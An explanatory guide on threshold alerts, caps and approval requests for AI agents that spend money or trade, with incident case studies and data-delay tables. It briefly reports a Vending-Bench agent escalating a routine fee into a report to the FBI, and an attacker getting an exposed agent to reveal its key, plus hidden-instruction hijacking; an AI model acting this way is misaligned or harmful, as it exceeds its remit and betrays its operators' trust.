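# Threshold Alerts for AI Agents That Spend Money or Hold Investments

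## What spending and loss alerts do

An AI agent is software that takes actions over many steps without a person approving each one. Some agents now spend money or hold investments for the people who run them, and they can act overnight, within seconds, and many times in a row. A spending or loss alert is a message sent to a person when an amount of money, such as the day's purchases or the fall in an account's value, passes a threshold that someone set beforehand. The alert doesn't stop spending or losses by itself, so whether it saves any money depends on who reads it, how soon, and what that person can do about it.

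The overseer is the person who receives the alert and has authority to act on it. The owner is the person or firm whose money the agent spends or invests. A customer who connects an agent to a personal brokerage account is both overseer and owner. In a company, the money belongs to the firm or its clients, and the overseer is usually an employee. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, holds the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, accountable for what the agents do. Robinhood (2026), an American brokerage that opened its accounts to customers' agents in May, likewise makes customers responsible for monitoring positions, but warns them that automated strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time.

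### How an agent comes to control money

An agent can run up costs even without a payment card, because most current agents call a language model repeatedly, and model providers typically charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that users easily underestimate these accumulating costs. They give the example of a person who asks an agent to build the best app it can. The person doesn't mention money but certainly cares what the app costs to build.

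Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes how an agent gets a single-use card number from Link, a consumer wallet run by the payments company Stripe. Link can restrict the number to a given amount, currency and merchant, and the agent never sees the customer's real card details. Other agents pay sellers directly. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), a test of agents that hold their own wallets, uses x402, a payment system through which an agent can buy data one request at a time. Once such a payment settles on a blockchain, the seller keeps the money even if the agent later corrects its work.

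Other agents hold investments. Robinhood customers can open a separate account for an agent, which can trade only with the funds they deposit there. At the end of September, the company began offering ready-made trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). A customer can tell such an agent to check the market every morning or run a strategy overnight. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has let AI assistants trade and pay from user accounts since June, within limits that users set, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a more restrictive October pilot, in which Charles Schwab connects traders' AI models to its systems but does not let them move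 client funds.

Unlike in the other two cases, an investment account can lose value while the agent does nothing. The user also has to commit money before anyone can check the result. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that a group of researchers make this point about currency trading and similar tasks. The categories also overlap. Robinhood plans to charge customers the standard token rate for most of the models behind its trading agents, so a customer can lose money on the trades and also pay for the computing that produced them.

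### Two example agents

Two agents, both invented, will serve for the worked examples.

The purchasing agent buys software, data and supplies for a small firm. The firm is the owner and its office manager is the overseer. The agent normally spends an average of $200 a day, or about $6,000 in a 30-day month. The standard deviation, which measures how far daily spending typically strays from that average, is $40. If daily spending follows a bell curve, about two days in three fall within one standard deviation of the average (between $160 and $240) and about nineteen in twenty fall within two (between $120 and $280). Each day's spending is independent of the others, so an expensive Monday doesn't change the chance of an expensive Tuesday. Software refuses any purchase that would take the month's total above $7,500.

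The trading agent manages $100,000 for a client of an investment firm. The client is the owner, and a portfolio manager at the firm is the overseer. The account has no expected gain or loss, and its daily changes in value have a standard deviation of 1%, or about $1,000. Real strategies are rarely this simple, but these assumptions make it possible to calculate how often chance alone would produce a loss of a given size.

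### One payment under three controls

On the morning of the 27th, the purchasing agent has spent $5,200, exactly its usual amount. It sets out to buy a one-year licence for design software at $2,400.

Suppose the firm's only control is an alert for when a day's spending passes an illustrative threshold of $500. When the agent makes the $2,400 payment, the monitoring system adds it to the day's total, finds that the total has passed $500, and sends the office manager a message. By then the money has gone. If the purchase was a mistake, the office manager can ask the seller for a refund and stop the agent from making the same mistake again in the afternoon. So the alert protects the money the agent has not yet spent, but only if somebody reads the message in time. The agent never has to wait, and at its normal rate of spending the day's total would almost never reach $500, so the office manager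 only rarely has to spend a few minutes on an alert.

A cap is a level at which software blocks spending or trading automatically. The firm's monthly cap is $7,500, so the software refuses the $2,400 licence payment, which would raise the month's spending from $5,200 to $7,600. This works even when nobody is awake, and however quickly purchases are made, they can't take the month's total above the cap. But a cap can also block purchases the firm needs. If it needs the licence, it has to go without until the next month or until someone raises the cap. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe the equivalent problem with computing, where a user hits a hard usage limit in the middle of a task and the tokens already used on the unfinished answer are wasted.

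A spending cap also needs to cover any agents to which the first agent passes work. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, gives each run a budget in tokens, tool calls and dollars and ends the run when any limited amount reaches zero. If an agent passes work to another agent, the framework takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget. Otherwise, if a firm set a limit of $100, five agents could each spend $100.

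An approval request is a question that a person must answer before the agent acts. A firm might require one for every payment above $1,000. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes how this works in Link. The agent submits the amount, the seller and a description of at least 100 characters explaining what it is buying and why. The customer sees the request on a phone or on the web, while the agent checks repeatedly for an answer. If the customer approves, Link releases the card details and the agent pays. If the customer has not answered after 30 minutes, the request expires and the agent has to create a new one. The agent must also ask again if the price rises, for example because the seller adds tax at checkout.

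Of the three controls, only an approval request lets the office manager judge the licence purchase before the payment is made, and so block a mistaken purchase while allowing a sensible one. But the agent has to wait for an answer, and the request lapses if the office manager spends the morning in a meeting. The office manager also has to review good purchases as carefully as bad ones. If the firm required approval for everything, and the usual $200 a day consisted of ten small purchases, the office manager would receive 300 requests a month.

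People do not keep approving every action for long. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises research by the AI company Anthropic on its coding agent, in which experienced users moved from approving each action to letting the agent run and interrupting it when something looked wrong. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from the same research that newer users, with fewer than 50 sessions, switched on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These people were writing software and may well be more careful with a payment, but the shift suggests that approval requests work best when they are few.

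The usual way to keep them few is to ask only about certain actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a rule under which the agent turns to a person if any one of three conditions holds:

- its estimated chance of success is below a set level;
- the action is irreversible;
- the cost exceeds the amount that the agent may spend on its own.

The rule is unclear because the textbook counts purchases as irreversible actions. Taken literally, it would require approval for every purchase, and the spending limit would matter only for costs such as computing. IMDA's guidance is similarly unclear. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may call for approval, but elsewhere it describes an agent that asks only about payments above a predefined amount. For an agent that buys things all day, a threshold like this is the workable option, though it means that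 some small payments will be wrong and nobody will have checked them beforehand.

In practice, firms combine these controls. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, lets customers set a spending limit on the agent's card, and lets them require manual approval for each card purchase. The trade notifications have no threshold, which is tolerable for an agent that trades twice a week but much less so for one that trades all day. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* describes a compromise in which the customer approves a budget once and the agent makes individual purchases within it without asking again.

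### Why tell a person at all

Software can block a payment when the person who would respond to an alert could be asleep, and some cloud providers offer automatic caps as well as alerts. People can still have a role when a cap is in place. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, an authorised person can lift the cap, after which the service may take up to an hour to recover.

Alerts involve a person mainly because the amount alone does not show whether the spending is justified. The $2,400 might be a sensible renewal that costs less than twelve monthly payments, or it might equally be a second licence for software that a colleague renewed last week. A program that only adds up dollars cannot distinguish the two, but the office manager can do so in a minute. It is worth giving the program more information, such as a list of existing licences, but it would still be unable to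 judge payments that depend on something the list leaves out.

Caps also miss losses that stay below them. If a fault makes the purchasing agent spend $240 a day instead of $200, the month ends at $7,200, still under the cap, and the firm has lost $1,200. Lowering the cap to $7,000 would barely help. It would block the agent only on the thirtieth day, after nearly all of the excess had been spent, and in a normal month it would leave room for only $1,000 of unusual but legitimate purchases. An alert can be set much closer to normal spending than a cap can, because checking a mistaken alert takes someone a few minutes, whereas a mistaken block makes the firm lose a purchase.

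The case for having a person decide is even stronger with investments, because losses are a normal part of investing. Under the bell-curve assumption, the trading agent loses $1,000 or more on about one trading day in six, or around 40 days a year, even when nothing is wrong. Software that halted trading each time would make the agent useless. A halt also might not stop the loss, because any shares the agent holds would keep rising and falling in value. Selling them would end the exposure but give up any recovery. Whether to hold or sell depends on why the account fell and how much the client can afford to lose, and the portfolio manager is in a position to know both.

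Alerts don't help when an agent can lose money faster than anyone can respond. If an agent could lose more than its owner can afford in five minutes, and the overseer typically takes an hour to answer, the response will come too late. That case needs a cap, set at the most the owner can afford to lose. Large individual payments that nobody can reverse should require approval. Alerts are for the wide range of cases in between, where something may be wrong and a person still has time to find out.

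### The order of the decisions

The design of an alert starts with the failures it should catch, and recorded incidents are a better guide to these than imagination. The designer has to know which failures matter before choosing what to measure, because a duplicate purchase and a slow rise in daily spending leave different traces. The threshold comes after that choice, since spending $500 in a day is different from going $500 over budget in a month. A single threshold may be too late for some failures and too sensitive for others, so the designer may need several. The designer also has to decide what to conclude when spending or losses repeatedly pass the same level.

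An overseer who receives too many unimportant messages will stop reading them closely, so the designer has to count the alerts a given setup will produce and may have to change the thresholds. Each alert also needs an agreed response, including what happens if the overseer does not answer. When the owner is someone other than the overseer, as with the trading agent's client, the firm must decide which losses to report to the owner and how soon.

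## How agents overspend and lose money

An agent can lose a large sum within a minute or a small one over several months. Repeated payments show up as a burst of activity, but a gradual rise in costs is visible only when someone adds up several days of spending. Many of the public incidents involve computing bills, probably because programmers report software faults openly while firms have little reason to publicise a bad purchase.

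### A catalogue of 63 overruns

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents ran over budget between 2023 and 2026. Khan searched the fault reports of 21 agent-building projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". To qualify, a project needed at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, and either a setting to limit costs or a fault report about runaway spending.

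The catalogue contains the 110 of 167 candidate reports that recorded a loss or a jump in token use, explained what had gone wrong, or included an acknowledgement from the developers. In 63 of the 110, a user reported an actual overrun. Most of the other 47 were requests for a spending limit or developers' admissions that their software lacked one.

A second person, who had not seen the original labels, reclassified the entries as fixed faults, unfixed faults, developers' comments or feature requests. The two raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings (89%), though three of the 113 were left over from an earlier numbering of the entries. Two people sorting at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 35%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. The result is (0.89 − 0.35) / (1 −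 0.35), or about 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement, so other people could probably reproduce the labels. The figure of 63 is less certain, because the second rater did not check the separate step in which Khan identified the confirmed incidents.

The raters agreed much less about the causes, with a kappa of 0.44. Khan's counts of causes cover all 110 entries, not just the confirmed incidents. Repeated retries formed the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by difficulty seeing what the agent was spending, with 22. In another 13, the text sent to the model kept growing. Twelve involved software without a proper budget setting, and 11 involved agents that passed work to other agents. Many entries could fit more than one group. For example, one user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the software ignored the setting, so the case belongs under both retries and ignored settings.

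Most of the money lost in the catalogued cases comes from one report, by a user who lost about $2,150. The best-known press stories involve far larger sums, but open-source projects are likely to attract individuals and small firms with modest budgets.

The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported overruns, then searched them for words that describe overruns, and there is no count of the agents that ran without trouble. The catalogue also omits commercial products whose fault reports are private. As a check, Khan looked at 20 popular projects chosen without the budget keywords and found likely cases in 12. This suggests that the problem extends beyond the original selection, but only one person classified these cases, and a project counts once whether one user overspent or thousands did. Yearly entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in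 2025, but many more people were using agents by then.

Khan also found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but a collection of reported overruns would contain few such cases even if prevention usually worked.

### Fast loops

An agent that meets an error often tries again, and each attempt can cost money. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent that got stuck in a retry loop and made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software in less than an hour. The loop cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. The case comes from a report by Mandiant, Google's cybersecurity consultancy.

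*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post on the software company Workloft's blog, adds that the trigger was a corrupted empty value in a ledger. A formatting tool failed on the value, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Help Net Security does not mention this, so the trigger is less certain than the size of the bill.

Each request cost about $3.30 on average, too little to trigger a check on individual payments. But the agent was making at least 250 requests a minute, which cost more than $800. The problem would have shown up first in the number of requests. A $500 alert on total spending would have gone off within about 36 seconds if the cost data had been up to date.

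With up-to-date billing data and a person who could stop the agent within ten minutes, an alert would have limited the loss from the empty ledger cell to roughly $9,000, saving about $41,000. A cap would have saved more. Churchill argues that an alert could not have helped because the run would have been over by the time it arrived, which is true if the billing data take an hour to appear.

Some signs of a fault appear in measures other than dollars. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026 edition) recommends an alert when the ratio between the tokens an agent sends to a model and those it receives suddenly jumps. The alert is meant to catch attacks, such as hidden instructions that hijack an agent. A loop that repeatedly sends the same long text might also change the ratio, but it might not, because the model's answers can be long too.

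An agent can also run up a large bill with few actions if it rents something that charges by the hour. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to map a hobbyist computer network using machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Kelly's summary on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, the agent asked the network's volunteers to register it on 9 May 2026. After roughly a day its operator stopped it, complaining of the cost, and about an hour later an email to the network's mailing list reported an AWS bill of $6,531.30.

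The operator reported the size of the bill in an email that also asked for donations, and Kelly notes that outsiders can't check the underlying records. Lan Tian's passages on "Gaslighting the AI Agent" and "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic" suggest that other people drove up some of the cost. If the charges built up evenly over a day, they came to about $270 an hour. The earliest sign would have been the rented machines, since their hourly price was known before they had cost much.

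### Slow drift

Costs can also rise gradually, without any single expensive action. One cause is that an agent typically sends the language model the whole conversation so far at each step, so that the model can take earlier work into account. Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens. The agent sends 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth. The hundredth step costs a hundred times as much as the first, although the agent is doing the same kind of work. Over all hundred steps, the agent sends 5,050,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 if it had sent only the new text each time.

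Software usually shortens the conversation to prevent this, but the shortening can also go wrong. Khan describes a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, who spent $235 in four days, or about $59 a day, because a fault made the agent shorten its conversation repeatedly. Somebody who expected to spend $10 a day would notice this on the next bill, but a firm with 50 programmers might not.

A running total of spending can reveal a drift while each day still looks ordinary. In the earlier example, a fault raises the purchasing agent's daily spending from $200 to $240. A typical day is then only one standard deviation above normal, which isn't suspicious. Over ten days, however, the agent spends an extra $400. Random variation partly cancels out over that period, so the standard deviation of the ten-day total is $40 × √10, or about $126. The total is therefore more than three standard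 deviations above normal, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand ten-day periods. If the agent does similar tasks repeatedly, the cost per task may reveal the fault sooner, because it doesn't change when the agent simply has more work to do.

None of this works if the spending figures are wrong, and several entries in the catalogue involve missing or incorrect usage data. Khan simulated a model provider that reported only a fifth of the true usage to a program with a cap. All 1,000 simulated runs went over the cap, by an average of 138%. When the program checked its records against the true bill after every three requests, 593 runs still went over, but the average excess fell to 23%. The program could not detect the missing charges between checks.

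### Many users on one account

When several agents or people share an account, their total spending can be excessive even if each spends a reasonable amount. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America* (2026) reports a much larger figure than any in Khan's catalogue. An AI consultant said a client had spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to put usage limits on its employees' licences for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The spending came from many employees rather than one runaway agent. The story relies on the consultant's word alone, and Axios names neither the consultant nor the client.

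If it is true, the firm was spending almost $17 million a day, and anyone watching its total would have seen the problem on the first morning. Watching each employee's spending would have been less reliable. Spread over 50,000 employees, $500 million comes to $10,000 each, which would stand out in most jobs but perhaps not among programmers who run agents all day. Axios also quotes a technology chief whose employees used AI models to check the weather. Alerts on individual spending would not catch that, although the cost adds up across a large firm.

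Agents that share a budget can also overspend when they check it at the same time. Khan tested this with three agents and a shared budget of 60 units, where each agent's request cost 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded a payment, saw enough money for their own request and went ahead. Together they spent 69 units in each of the 30 trials. The overspending disappeared when the program set money aside during the check. But the program set aside 31 units per request to be safe, so the budget had room for only one of the three agents.

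Thieves can also run up charges on a company's account. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on criminals who steal the keys that give a company's software access to AI models and resell the access. In one case, a thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. To the victim's overseer, the theft would at first look much like an agent's mistake, because spending would suddenly rise on an account that the company's own agents also use.

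One group of thieves tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' security alerts. A spending alert would have helped only once serious use began. A record of which keys were used, and from where, could have shown the theft earlier.

Stolen access can also go unnoticed for much longer. According to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*, an attacker found an exposed control page for an agent at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and got the agent to reveal its key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR valued at about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day on average. A separate total for each key would have made that spending easier to see than one total for the whole organisation, especially because METR's normal work involves running AI models at length.

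### One large wrong payment

An overseer gets some warning of loops and drift, because most of the money is spent after the first sign of trouble, but no warning of a single large payment. Large single payments are a danger mainly with agents that buy goods or transfer money, since spending on computing rarely happens that way. The largest single request in Khan's catalogue involved up to 2 million tokens, which would cost $10 at an illustrative price of $5 per million.

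A small example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business tasks, had a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In its 2025 report, Anthropic traced the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which the agent then priced below what it had paid. An alert on the size of the order would have given the earliest warning, but only after the order had gone through. Comparing the purchase price with the planned selling price would have exposed the mistake even in an order of normal size.

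A payment's size reveals a mistake only when the amount is unusual. If the purchasing agent pays an ordinary $300 invoice twice, neither payment looks odd. The sign of a duplicate is that both payments have the same seller, amount and invoice number.

### Bad business decisions

The rest of Project Vend's losses came from decisions that would each have looked harmless. The shop started with about $1,000 in spring 2025 and had less than $800 after roughly a month. The agent let customers talk it into discounts and gave some items away. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. An alert on spending or losses would not have caught the missed sale, because the shop's balance did not change. Tracking profit per sale would have revealed the discounts much sooner than the balance did. By the project's second phase, which Anthropic described in December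 2025, newer models and better tools had largely eliminated the weeks with losses.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500, orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. In the original 2025 paper, Backlund and Petersson found that the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made a healthy profit on average, but every model had some runs that went wrong. For example, an agent might believe a delivery had arrived when it had not, and never recover. In one run, the agent decided to close the business and treated the continuing daily fee as a crime to report to the FBI.

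These failures drain the account slowly. Once sales stop, the agent loses $2 a day, so an alert for a 10% fall in its $500 would take 25 days to arrive. The lack of sales would be noticeable within a day or two. Newer models perform far better on a later version of the test. Andon Labs reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. However, average profits don't show whether occasional runs still collapse, and an overseer needs to hear about those runs.

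### Market losses

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives in a contest called Alpha Arena. Over the 17-day first season, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost money, from about 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to about 63% for GPT-5. The weakest accounts lost much of their money in the first week, over a series of trades rather than in one crash.

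One short contest cannot separate skill from luck, and newer models have since replaced all six, but the contest does show how quickly leverage magnifies losses. The models could use leverage, meaning they could take positions larger than the money in their accounts. With ten times leverage, a 5% fall in the market costs the trader half of the money put up. The invented trading agent's account would typically move by about 4% over 17 trading days (1% × √17), so a 31% loss there would almost certainly mean something had gone wrong. For a trader with leverage, the size of the position relative to the account is the earliest signal, because it shows, before the market moves, how much the account could lose.

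The DeepSeek account had roughly doubled by late October, then lost nearly all of that gain but still finished ahead of its starting point. An alert based on losses from the original $10,000 would never have triggered, even though the account's drawdown, the fall from its highest earlier value, was nearly half. An owner who had planned to withdraw the gains would want to know about that fall, though one who regards them as winnings may not mind.

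### How long an overseer has

The pace of these losses varies widely. The table shows the average time it took to lose $1,000 in each case, estimated from the reported loss and its duration. Bursts of spending would have been faster. The DN42 figure assumes the bill built up over about one day.

| Case | Reported loss | Average time to lose $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' unlimited Claude licences | $500 million in a month | 5 seconds |
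| Stolen key used by resellers | Nearly $1 million in under 8 hours | 30 seconds |
| Accounting agent in a loop | About $50,000 in under an hour | 70 seconds |
| METR's stolen key | About $600,000 in three weeks | 50 minutes |
| Agent mapping the DN42 network | $6,531 in about a day | 4 hours |
| GPT-5 in Alpha Arena | About $6,300 in 17 days | 3 days |
| Claude Code fault | $235 in four days | 17 days |
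| Project Vend's shop | About $200 in a month | 5 months |

An overseer who takes an hour to respond to an alert about the accounting agent would be too late to save anything. If alerted on the first day, the same overseer would have limited further losses from METR's stolen key to about $1,200.

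## Choosing what to measure

An alert compares a quantity with a threshold, so it won't catch a failure that barely changes the quantity. The choice of measure can even determine whether an investment account shows a gain or a loss. The figures also have to arrive in time and come from a source that doesn't rely on the agent being right.

### Measures of spending

The total to date is everything the agent has spent since the start of a period, such as a month. It is the simplest figure to obtain, and cloud providers base their standard alerts on it. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* lists default alerts at 50%, 90% and 100% of a budget, all based on actual spending. However, an alert on the total can reveal a fault late. If a fault makes the purchasing agent spend an extra $1,000 on the 3rd of the month, the total reaches $1,600, which the firm would normally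 see on the 8th. An alert at $3,000, half the usual monthly spending, would not go off until the 10th.

Credits can distort the total too. By default, Google Cloud subtracts discounts and promotional credits before comparing costs with the threshold, so an agent can use up a large credit without setting off an alert. This setting could hide a theft like the one METR suffered, in which the attacker used up credits. Google also lets customers count costs before credits are subtracted, which is safer for catching faults.

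Burn rate is the money spent per unit of time. It reveals a fast spending loop early, but the result depends on the averaging period. The $2,400 design licence averages $2,400 an hour over one hour and $100 an hour over a day. With a short period, an alert arrives sooner, but ordinary large purchases also trigger it. Burn rate is a poor guide to slow drift, because the purchasing agent's faulty $240 a day is only $10 an hour, compared with the usual $8.33.

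Neither figure includes the agent's commitments that have not been billed yet. If the purchasing agent takes out a twelve-month subscription at $150 a month, the total rises by $150 although the firm owes $1,800. For rented machines like the DN42 agent's, the commitment is roughly the hourly price times the hours they will run. Someone has to guess those hours, and the firm may be able to cancel, so this estimate can overstate the eventual cost. But leaving out the commitment can make a stopped agent look cheaper than it is. Nambi (2026) notes in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* that Google's spending caps stop new usage charges but not fixed commitment fees.

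A projected month-end total estimates the month's spending from the spending so far. The simplest version divides the total to date by the days elapsed and multiplies by the days in the month. If the purchasing agent drifts from its usual $200 a day to $240, it will have spent $2,400 after ten days of a 30-day month, and the projection will be $7,200. An office manager is more likely to react to a projected overrun of $1,200 than to the $400 overspent so far. But the projection has only multiplied the $400 by three, and it multiplies chance variation in the same way. Early in the month, one large purchase can make the projection far too high. If the agent buys the $2,400 licence on the 1st along with its usual $200 of supplies, the projection is $78,000.

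Commercial forecasts use more history. AWS needs about five weeks of usage data before it can produce one, so an alert based on a forecast can't go off in a new account's first month, when the owner knows least about how the agent behaves.

Cost per completed task is total spending on tasks, including failed ones, divided by the number the agent completes. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at $2 each. The cost per completed task is $2.50 if it completes eight but $5 if it completes only four, although total spending and burn rate are the same. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, guidance for firms that run agents, recommends tracking this figure alongside tokens per session and how often the agent calls other software. It treats billing data as a backstop for catching gradual cost increases.

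A single expensive task is weak evidence of a fault. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software repairs, four times each. For a given model and repair, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as many in some cases. Human estimates of difficulty help only slightly in predicting token use. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. An alert on the average across many tasks is therefore much more informative than an alert on each task.

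Bai and colleagues also found that models generally used more tokens on repairs that every model failed than on repairs that every model solved. An agent that starts failing is therefore likely to cost more per completed task, because it completes fewer tasks and spends more on each failure. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, so a count of repeated actions might show the problem earlier than the cost does.

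Cost per task stays normal even if an agent produces a thousand reports that nobody wants, as long as each costs the usual amount. It also depends on an accurate count of completed tasks, so a test or a person should confirm completion.

### Measures of investment losses

If the trading agent buys shares for $10,000 and sells them for $8,500, it has a realised loss of $1,500. If it still holds the shares when they are worth $8,500, the loss is unrealised and may grow or disappear. An alert based only on realised losses would never go off for an agent that never sells its losing shares, so the overseer should normally track both together. An unrealised loss is only as reliable as the price used to calculate it. Shares in a large company have a current price throughout the trading day, but an asset last traded a week ago may now be worth much less than its last price.

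The overseer also needs a value from which to count. Suppose the trading agent's account starts at $100,000, rises to $120,000 and falls to $105,000. Writing the values in thousands, with a fixed baseline at the start:

- loss from baseline = (baseline − current value) / baseline = (100 − 105) / 100 = −5%, which is a gain;
- drawdown = (highest earlier value − current value) / highest earlier value = (120 − 105) / 120 = 12.5%.

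Both figures are correct. Which one matters to the client depends on what plans, if any, the client has for the gains, as with the DeepSeek account in Alpha Arena.

Drawdown, the loss from an account's highest value, is usually better for catching faults than loss from the starting value, because earlier gains can't hide a new problem. If an account grew from $100,000 to $120,000, an alert set at a 10% loss from the starting value wouldn't go off until the account fell to $90,000, a quarter below its highest value.

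But drawdown also builds up by chance. After a year of 250 trading days, an account with the trading agent's 1% daily variation would on average be roughly 11% below its high even if nothing were wrong. A fixed baseline avoids this only if someone updates it from time to time, and each update removes earlier losses from the figure. If the baseline is reset at the start of a quarter, when the account is at $105,000, the earlier fall from $120,000 is no longer counted. European law specifies which baseline a firm must use for some client reports, as the section on reporting losses to the owner explains.

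The program should adjust for deposits and withdrawals before it calculates a loss. If the client takes $20,000 out of a $100,000 account, a program that tracks only the account's value will report a 20% drawdown. A $20,000 deposit could hide a loss of the same size.

All of these figures measure losses that have already happened, while exposure measures what could still be lost. If the trading agent has $10,000 in shares and $90,000 in cash, a 20% fall in the shares costs $2,000. If it has put all $100,000 into the same shares, the fall costs $20,000. In both cases, the account shows no loss the day before the fall. If the agent sells borrowed shares to bet on a fall, its possible loss has no upper limit, because the price can keep rising.

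Exposure can give a warning before the market moves, but it can't show that anything is wrong, since a large position may be what the client asked for. It is most useful when the client has agreed a maximum, because the portfolio manager can compare the position with it. A spending cap serves the same purpose. On the morning of the 27th, the purchasing agent had spent $5,200 of its $7,500 cap, so it could still lose $2,300 that month.

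### Data delay

Data delay is the time between the agent spending or losing money and the monitoring system showing it. During that time the loss keeps growing, and nobody can see it:

unseen spending = burn rate × data delay

If a fault costs $300 an hour and the spending figures arrive 8 hours late, the fault has already cost $2,400 when it first shows up in them. An alert set at $500 of excess spending would go off when the true excess was $2,900. Google Cloud advises customers to set budgets below their available funds because of this delay. The next section covers how much room to leave.

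The table applies the same calculation to published update times. Most of these times come from the companies' own documentation, including Snowflake's *Cost management* (2025), Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) and pages by AWS and Oracle. The general Google figure comes from Google's billing documentation, as quoted in the forum thread *Are there any APIs to get billing costs?* The Azure figure comes from *Data Health & Freshness*, documentation by Cloudaware, which sells cost-tracking software.

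| Source of the figures | Published update time | Cost of a $300-an-hour fault by then |
|---|---|---|
| Google spending caps on AI services | Within minutes | $50 after ten minutes |
| Snowflake budgets, one-hour setting | 1 hour | $300 |
| Huawei Cloud budget alerts | Hourly | $300 |
| Oracle databases on Google Cloud | Up to 8 hours | Up to $2,400 |
| AWS budgets | Typically every 8–12 hours | $2,400–$3,600 |
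| Google Cloud billing in general | Typically within a day, sometimes longer | Up to $7,200, sometimes more |
| Microsoft Azure billing exports | Usually daily | About $7,200 |

These figures can understate the delay, because a charge may take time to reach the provider's billing system before an update can include it. AWS warns that costs can pass a threshold before the notice arrives. Its daily budgets use the previous full day's spending, because AWS considers three updates a day too few to catch overspending the same day. Other software can add to the delay. Vantage, a cost-tracking service, hides the latest two days by default because the data are often incomplete.

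Sometimes the data stop altogether. Harness' *GCP Billing Delay* (2026) reproduces a Google notice about delayed exports of billing data, a problem Google reported on 14 January and fixed on 18 January. A fault wasting $300 an hour would have cost $28,800 over those four days without setting off any alert that relied on the export. Google told users to check its billing website in the meantime, according to Terra's *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery*, but an automatic alert can't do that unless someone has programmed it to. A second alert, triggered when no new data arrive, would warn the overseer that the first one isn't working.

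Some services provide faster figures. In July 2026, Google announced a preview of spending caps for AI services such as the Gemini API, which lets software use Google's models. Nambi, a product manager at Google, writes that these caps take effect within minutes. Snowflake charges customers extra for the computing used by hourly updates, which could easily be worthwhile for an agent that can spend hundreds of dollars an hour.

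A firm can often estimate its spending on language models before the bill arrives, because providers typically report the tokens used with each response and a program can multiply them by the published prices. The program has to count each type of token separately, because a token the model writes costs far more than one the provider has stored from an earlier step. Khan's simulation of a provider that reported a fifth of the true usage shows why the program should still check the estimate against the bill.

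Bills can change after the month ends. Google Cloud keeps adding late charges to a monthly budget for the first two days of the next month, and Cloudaware reports that some AWS charges and discounts arrive days or weeks late. AWS's *Knowing the differences between Billing and Cost Explorer data* says that two AWS cost displays can show different figures because they update at different times. It is better to base alerts on a fast estimate and use the final invoice for accounts.

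Investment prices usually arrive quickly while a market is open, so data delays matter less for investments. The longer gaps come when the market is closed. If bad news breaks on a Saturday, a stock may open 10% lower on Monday. No alert could have given the portfolio manager a chance to sell before then, and only a limit on exposure would have reduced the loss.

### Taking figures from outside the agent

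The figures should come from payment, billing or brokerage records, not from the agent's own account. Whatever makes the agent overspend may also make it wrong about how much it has spent. If a Vending-Bench agent that wrongly believed a delivery had arrived also kept the accounts, they would show stock it didn't have.

The DN42 case shows the problem. Waxell's *AI Agent Cost Controls* (2026), which summarises Lan Tian's account, reports that the operator later blamed repeated deployments of the same template, which had duplicated the rented machines, while the agent had given a different explanation. A series of credit card charges alerted the operator. AWS later reduced the bill from $6,531 to $1,894, so even the provider's first figure was not the final cost.

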